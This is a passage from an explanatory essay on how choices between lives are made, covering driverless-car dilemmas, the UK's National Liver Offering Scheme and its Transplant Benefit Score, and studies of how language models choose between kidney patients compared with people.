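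Hölzer's main argument is about uncertainty. Suppose the car isn't sure that the four pedestrians are there at all. If they aren't, swerving kills the passenger for nothing. On the figures above, swerving leads to fewer expected deaths if the chance that they are real is more than about 26%. But false alarms may be more common than real dilemmas, which are very rare. If a fleet's sensors falsely detect a crowd ten times for every genuine case, the chance that a given crowd is real is 1 in 11, or 9%, and the car should brake. Hölzer's argument for braking therefore depends heavily on how good the sensors are and, unlike Lawlor's, will weaken if they improve.

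### Rare crashes and ordinary driving

Many engineers and philosophers think this discussion is irrelevant because such dilemmas hardly ever happen. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car moving slowly enough to choose whom to hit can probably avoid hitting anyone. If it is moving too fast to stop, it probably can't control where it goes.

Keeling answers that a case can be informative without occurring. No gas is ideal, yet the ideal gas law describes how pressure, volume and temperature change together in real gases. Similarly, the skidding motorcyclist gives us a reason to think that harm isn't the only thing that matters, and if that is true, it is also true on ordinary roads. This is a fair reply to people who call such cases irrelevant, but it doesn't show that the cases deserve so much of a designer's time.

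Another problem with the objection is how much ordinary driving resembles the dilemmas. Li and Okhrin say that extreme cases can obscure ethical decisions such as how closely to follow another car, how to handle a busy intersection and when to yield to pedestrians. Each decision shifts a little risk from one person to another, and a fleet makes such decisions millions of times.

Suppose a car has to pass between a cyclist and a truck. These are the chances of a death, with invented numbers:

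| Position | Cyclist, per 100 million passes | Passenger, per 100 million passes | Deaths in a billion passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lane | 3 | 1 | 30 cyclists and 10 passengers |
| Nearer the truck | 2 | 2.5 | 20 cyclists and 25 passengers |

The middle of the lane has the lower total, 40 deaths against 45, but the position nearer the truck is better for whoever faces the greater risk, 2.5 against 3. Ana and Ben's disagreement applies here too, even though no passenger would notice the maneuver, and every car that passes a cyclist has to take some position in the lane. Many people ride in cars on some days and cycle on others, and they can ask which position gives them the better chance overall. Someone who cycles everywhere is simply worse off if the fleet keeps to the middle.

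## Algorithms and language models that choose between patients

Unlike driverless cars in Germany, the program that matches donated livers with patients in the United Kingdom has taken people's ages into account since 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ donation, calls it the National Liver Offering Scheme. The program ranks the patients on the national waiting list for each liver, so about a dozen times a week it has to choose between patients, as the rescuer has to choose between Ana and Ben.

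### Need, utility and benefit

Before 2018, each liver went first to a transplant center near the donor, and the center chose a patient by estimated need. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) describes how a working group began looking for a replacement in November 2013. Its task was to find the method with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. The British Liver Trust, a charity, explains the three aims that were available:

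- *Need*: the sickest patient goes first.
- *Utility*: the liver goes to whoever would live longest after the transplant.
- *Benefit*: the liver goes to whoever would gain the most extra time from it.

Each aim can pick a different person. Suppose three patients match the same liver (the numbers are invented):

| Patient | Years left without the liver | Years left with it | Years gained | Aim that picks this patient |
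|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | Need |
| Hugh | 2 | 12 | 10 | Benefit |
| Iris | 8 | 15 | 7 | Utility |

Despite the names, a utilitarian who counts years would follow the benefit aim rather than the utility aim. Under the utility aim, Iris gets the liver because she would live longest with it, but she would also live for eight years without it. The three patients have a total of 17.5 years left if she gets it and 20.5 if Hugh does, as he would under the benefit aim.

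Need resembles leximin only if "worst off" means having the least time left. Suppose Gita is 70 and Hugh is 25. Without the liver, she would die at 70 and he would die at 27. If we judge people by their whole lives, as we did with Ana and Ben, Hugh is much worse off, so leximin would probably favor him, but a doctor who puts the sickest first would choose Gita.

In November 2014 the working group recommended benefit, which NHS Blood and Transplant describes as combining need with utility.

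### How the score works

Some patients come ahead of any score, including people whose own liver has suddenly failed and people who need several organs. For most of the others, the program goes through four steps:

1. It takes 28 facts about the donor and the patient, such as the donor's age and the patient's latest test results.
2. It predicts how much of the next five years the patient would live with this particular liver.
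3. It predicts how much of the next five years the patient would live without a transplant.
4. It subtracts the second prediction from the first. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score.

Let *W*(*t*) be the patient's chance of being alive on day *t* with the liver, and *N*(*t*) the chance without it. The score is the sum of *W*(*t*) − *N*(*t*) over the 1,826 days in five years. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and the hospital has 45 minutes to answer before the liver goes to the next patient.

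The scheme covers donors who died of a brain injury. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that the scheme used this score to offer 68% of these donors' livers in its first two years. The score doesn't apply to livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, which make up about half of all livers, and doctors at the nearest center choose who receives them.

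The score stops counting after five years. This matters a great deal, according to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* Most groups of patients would live for about 4.5 of the next five years with a transplant. Roughly 85% survive all five, which contributes 0.85 × 5 = 4.25 years to the average, and the other 15% bring it to 4.5 if they live for 20 months each. The following comparison is only an illustration:

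| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived out of the next five, with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Years lived out of the next five, without one | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| **Score** | **1.0** | **2.5** |
| All remaining years, with a transplant | 35 | 13 |
| All remaining years, without one | 6 | 2.5 |
| **Whole gain** | **29** | **10.5** |

The older patient gets the liver, scoring 2.5 to the younger patient's 1.0, although the younger patient would gain nearly three times as many years. The younger patient would score higher only if they became so ill that they were expected to live for less than two of the next five years.

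Since the figure with a transplant is about 4.5 for almost everyone, the score is roughly 4.5 minus the time a patient would live without one. Ranking patients by score is therefore nearly the same as ranking them by how soon they would die without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, although it was meant to measure benefit.

### Older and younger patients with the same disease

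Researchers tested this on records of 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002, together with some synthetic data. These are the median results, with survival and scores in days:

| | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (standard UK scale) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
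| Predicted survival without one | 263 | 861 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The two groups were equally ill by the usual blood tests, but the older group scored nearly twice as high. Almost all of the difference comes from the third row, where the groups are 598 days apart, compared with only 26 days in the second row. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, quotes the study's conclusion that some older people who weren't ill enough to join the waiting list would still have outscored many younger people with very urgent disease. A liver specialist in Birmingham told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

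The first of two complaints is that the predictions may be wrong. A 65-year-old will plausibly die sooner than a 35-year-old with the same blood tests, but 598 days is a big gap. The records of people waiting for a liver are also a biased guide to how long people live without one, because the sickest tend to leave the list early, by getting a transplant or dying. The American and Eurotransplant scores that the researchers used for comparison didn't give priority by age.

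The other complaint is about the five-year period, and it would apply even if every prediction were correct. The developers chose that period because they had only five years of data readily available. A patient group objected in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It argued that a younger patient who dies loses more years, that younger patients haven't yet had the chance to live their lives, and that long waits harm their careers, families and contribution to society. The first reason is about the size of the benefit. The second is about who is worse off over a whole life, and would count even if both patients had the same number of years to gain. The contribution to society is a benefit to other people, which Broome wouldn't count as part of a patient's own claim.

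NHS Blood and Transplant can't easily defend the five-year limit on principle, because its own summary, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, says it expects the scheme to increase the number of life-years gained from transplants, and a score that stops at five years leaves out most of them. Someone without that aim could argue that everybody who will live for at least five years has an equal claim to a liver, however much longer they will live, just as pedestrians' remaining years shouldn't affect which of them a driverless car saves.

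A longer period would have drawbacks too. Predictions for 30 years are much less reliable than predictions for five, and under a score that covered whole lives, a 65-year-old would rarely get a liver that a 30-year-old could use. Whether that is fair depends partly on how bad death is at different ages. More data can make the score more accurate, but the designers would still have to decide how much the later years should count.

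### Deaths on the waiting list

Allen and colleagues, some of whom developed the scheme, used simulations to compare three ways of allocating livers: by predicted survival without a transplant, by predicted survival after one, and by the difference between the two. Allocating by the difference did best. After the scheme began, they found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years, and that patients lived longer from the day they joined the list. Survival after transplants didn't get worse.

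The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that in the three years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adult patients died, or left the list because their condition had deteriorated, within a year of joining. Since then the share has ranged from 6% to 12%. About 960 adults join the list each year, so one percentage point is nine or ten people. The best year was a large improvement on the years before the scheme, and the worst was slightly worse. The period since the scheme began includes the pandemic, when several transplant centers closed for a time.

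Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the old system did, but doubt that measuring benefit is the reason. The score may be better at finding the people who are about to die. Livers also began to go to patients anywhere in the country, which would have helped very sick people in regions with few donors even under the old measure of need. A comparison of deaths before and after 2018 can't separate these effects. That would require running the old measure on a national list.

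They also claim that predictive programs bring in utilitarian ethics because utilitarian ethics is easy to calculate. The liver scheme is an odd example, since by their own account it mostly puts the sickest first. Predictions are just as useful to someone who wants to help the worst off. The designers chose a utilitarian aim but approximated it so loosely that the program serves a different one.

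### Cancer, itching and one liver in ten

For the first three years, patients with liver cancer rarely received livers through the score. The program used separate formulas for people with and without cancer, based on different groups of patients. As a result, adding cancer to a patient's record, with everything else unchanged, *increased* the time the program predicted they would live without a transplant. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) drew attention to results like this in *The Lancet*. NHS Blood and Transplant had updated the formulas in October 2022.

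Defenders of the score replied in the same journal. According to a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, they said that young people with cancer often have more stable livers, that those who have an early transplant do badly because the cancer comes back, and that the new score had reduced deaths. Other doctors noted that a rival American score has its own problems with cancer patients. These are good reasons to check a simpler score before going back to it. More stable livers might also explain why people with cancer, as a group, live longer on the list, but they don't explain why a particular patient should drop down the list on developing a tumor.

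Even an accurate score would miss some patients. People with what doctors call a variant syndrome may not be close to death, but their illness can be unbearable. One woman with an incurable itch told the charities that she could hardly sleep or work. Another patient said of three years on the list, "I wasn't living; I was existing". The score counts days alive, however bad they are. On any theory of well-being these patients have a great deal to gain, but their scores would be low because they would probably survive the next five years anyway.

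The scheme uses a lottery for patients with variant syndromes. At the stage where the score would apply, the program randomly sends one liver in ten to a separate queue for these patients, ordered by waiting time. Of 4,910 livers that reached this stage outside the first wave of the pandemic, 491 went to that queue. Patients with variant syndromes made up 9% of new adult registrations just before the scheme began and 10% in 2024–25, so their group's chance of getting each liver is close to its share of the list. The lottery avoids the need to decide how many days of itching are as bad as one death. But under Broome's weighted lottery, the groups' chances should match their sizes only if their claims are equally strong on average.

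### What the review recommended

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, found out by accident that a score would determine whether she got a liver. As Narayanan and colleagues retell the *Financial Times* report, her doctors knew little about the score, and health officials repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand it. She learned how it treated people her age by trying out numbers in a web app that a surgeon had built. One of the six parts of a decision rule is when a person takes over, and the designers had chosen never to allow this. No doctor could override the score, and Meredith had nowhere to appeal.

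NHS Blood and Transplant commissioned a review, whose draft report was circulating by September 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from a charity for people with a disease of the bile ducts, sets out several of its recommendations:

- Base the score on need, and include quality of life and other clinical factors as well as the risk of death.
- Stop using age as an unadjusted variable.
- Introduce an appeals process immediately.
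- Give patients and doctors a tool for calculating scores.
- Bring cancer and variant syndromes into a single system, with extra points for certain diagnoses.

In December 2025, Manas announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the *Lancet* letter about implausible output.

The first recommendation drops benefit as the official aim, but this may change less than it seems to, because the score already came close to measuring need. The bigger changes are in how to measure need. If age no longer counts by itself, older and younger patients with the same blood tests should rank about equally, rather than 1,317 to 706. This removes the disadvantage that younger patients complained about, but gives them no credit for the decades they stand to gain. Adding quality of life brings the score closer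 to well-being, but brings back the problem of comparing one person's suffering with another's. According to the review, doctors have no validated tool for measuring quality of life in this setting.

The same organization has since decided to give children much higher priority for suitable hearts from adult donors, starting in December 2026 (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026). The old rules placed children behind adults for any heart from a donor aged 16 or over, and doctors and families had complained that children waited five times as long. Age will now count explicitly for hearts, while the liver review proposes to stop using it in its raw form. These positions are compatible if the aim is to give people of different ages similar access to an organ, but they are harder to reconcile if children are favored because they have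 more years to gain, since that would also apply to a 30-year-old with liver disease.

### Asking a language model

Anyone can inspect the formula for the liver score, but a language model has no such formula, so researchers have to present it with patients and see whom it picks. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models this way, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since replaced all nine, so the percentages below describe an earlier generation.

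In the first experiment, two patients needed the same kidney and could differ in age, in how much they drank before their diagnosis, and in how many family members depended on them. Each model went 60 times through the same 14 choices that a group of people had faced in an earlier study. Nine of the choices varied a single attribute, and five set attributes against each other.

When only age or drinking differed, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They disagreed more about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku consistently favored the patient with fewer people to support.

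The models' answers also varied much less than people's. People chose the less popular patient in each pair in 17.3% of their answers. Dickerson and colleagues list figures for eight models, which range from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 (2 of 840 answers) to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku (52 of 840).

This doesn't mean that a model is more rigid than a person. The 17.3% comes from different people disagreeing with each other, while the models' figures come from asking one system the same thing repeatedly. A single person might repeat the same answer just as often. Dickerson and colleagues reply that they aren't treating the model as a population. Hospitals would consult the same system for every patient, so the spread of its answers over many cases matters. The comparison is fair for that purpose. If a hundred doctors each judge one of a hundred similar pairs of patients, they choose the less popular kind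 of patient about 17 times, while one of these models chooses it between zero and six times.

A second experiment showed how the models combined attributes. Eight imaginary patients were either 30 or 70, had one drink a month or five a day, and were either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. Each of 289 people judged all 28 possible pairs. People generally gave age the most weight, but they could favor an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Regardless of the other attributes, the two DeepSeek models picked the younger patient and Llama 3.3 picked the lighter drinker. Under these rules, as under leximin, no advantage of one kind, however large, can make up for a small disadvantage of another.

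In harder cases with more attributes, the models gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours the patient would work after the transplant. People gave more weight to time on the waiting list and to obesity. Of these, only the years gained directly measure how much a patient's own life would improve. Waiting time is more naturally a matter of fairness, and work hours are mostly about what the patient would do for others.

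### The coin that models rarely tossed

Dickerson and colleagues then repeated the 14 choices with a third option, to flip a coin. People used it across nearly all the choices. The models hardly used it, apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which still chose it much less often than people did. The researchers tried other wordings, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", but the models rarely chose those either.

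The argument for choosing randomly between close claims doesn't depend on whether people like coin tosses. But if the argument is sound, a hospital can't expect a model like these to choose randomly without being told to. The hospital would have to decide for itself when claims are close, then use an ordinary program to make the random choice.

The researchers also tried to remove the difference by training four small open models on people's answers. Each of 132 people had judged 40 pairs of patients, and the models were trained on 30 of each person's answers. On the remaining 10, the accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58% to 77% when it had to pick a patient, and from 45% to 66% when it could flip a coin instead. A decision tree, a much simpler kind of program, reached 78% and 64% when fitted to the same answers.

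Before training, none of the four models chose the coin. After training, they chose it often, but apparently in the wrong cases. In more than 60% of the cases where a trained model chose the coin, the person had picked a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin. Dickerson and colleagues interpret this to mean that the models failed to learn *when* people are undecided.

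That conclusion may be too harsh. The models had a description of the patients but not of the person judging them, and people disagree about which cases are close. If everyone chose to toss a coin in a fifth of cases, at random, a model that did the same would miss 80% of any given person's coin tosses, and 80% of its own tosses would come where that person had picked a patient. A better test would be whether the model chooses the coin more often for the pairs that divide people most. Disagreement also limits how accurate a model can be. On the original 14 choices, a program that always gave the majority's answer would have been right only 83% of the time.

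### What a consistent ranking is evidence of

If a model's choices are consistent enough, we can use them to calculate an exchange rate between kinds of patient. We might ask it to choose between saving one patient of the first kind and several of the second, and add patients of the second kind until it picks each side half of the time. If that happens at three, we could say that the model values one patient of the first kind as much as three of the second. This rate looks like the common scale the rescuer lacked when she tried to compare Ana with Ben.

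A model's apparent preference between patients may only reflect how we asked. A model that tends to pick the first patient listed will seem to value that patient more unless we also ask with the order swapped. If a model must always choose, its answers will also produce an exchange rate between patients it would have treated alike if given the option. The Moral Machine survey had the same problem.

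Even if the results pass these checks, they don't show that the ranking is right. When the choice is between a 30-year-old who has five drinks a day and a 70-year-old who has one a month, DeepSeek-R1 very consistently picks the first and Llama 3.3 the second. If one of these patients should get the kidney, one of the models is wrong, and their consistency doesn't help us tell which. Claude 3.5 Haiku was just as consistent in picking people with fewer dependents. It is hard to think of a reasonable principle that counts having children to support against someone. A utilitarian would count the dependents' loss in the patient's favor, and on Broome's theory the number of dependents makes no difference to a patient's own claim.

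A model's inconsistency can be more informative than its consistency. If it prefers Gita to Hugh, Hugh to Iris and Iris to Gita, at least one of those choices must be mistaken, unless we deny, as some of Taurek's defenders do, that "better" is transitive. A consistent ranking avoids this problem, but that doesn't show the ranking is right, since saving patients in alphabetical order would be consistent too.

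Agreement with people is a somewhat better sign, since people at least have reasons we can ask about. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the public as they chose between kidney patients. Ten considered some facts in ways that a simple weighted sum would miss, such as counting a fact only past a threshold. Four changed their minds during the interview. Six said they weren't sure of their judgments, and some of them thought more information about the patients might change their decision.

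Keswani and colleagues treat this instability as a problem for modelling people's moral views, because the usual methods assume those views are stable. But a person who changes her mind after hearing a good argument may be closer to the truth than a model that gives the same answer 60 times, even though she is less consistent. And if two patients' claims are almost equal, a person is right to be unsure which is stronger.
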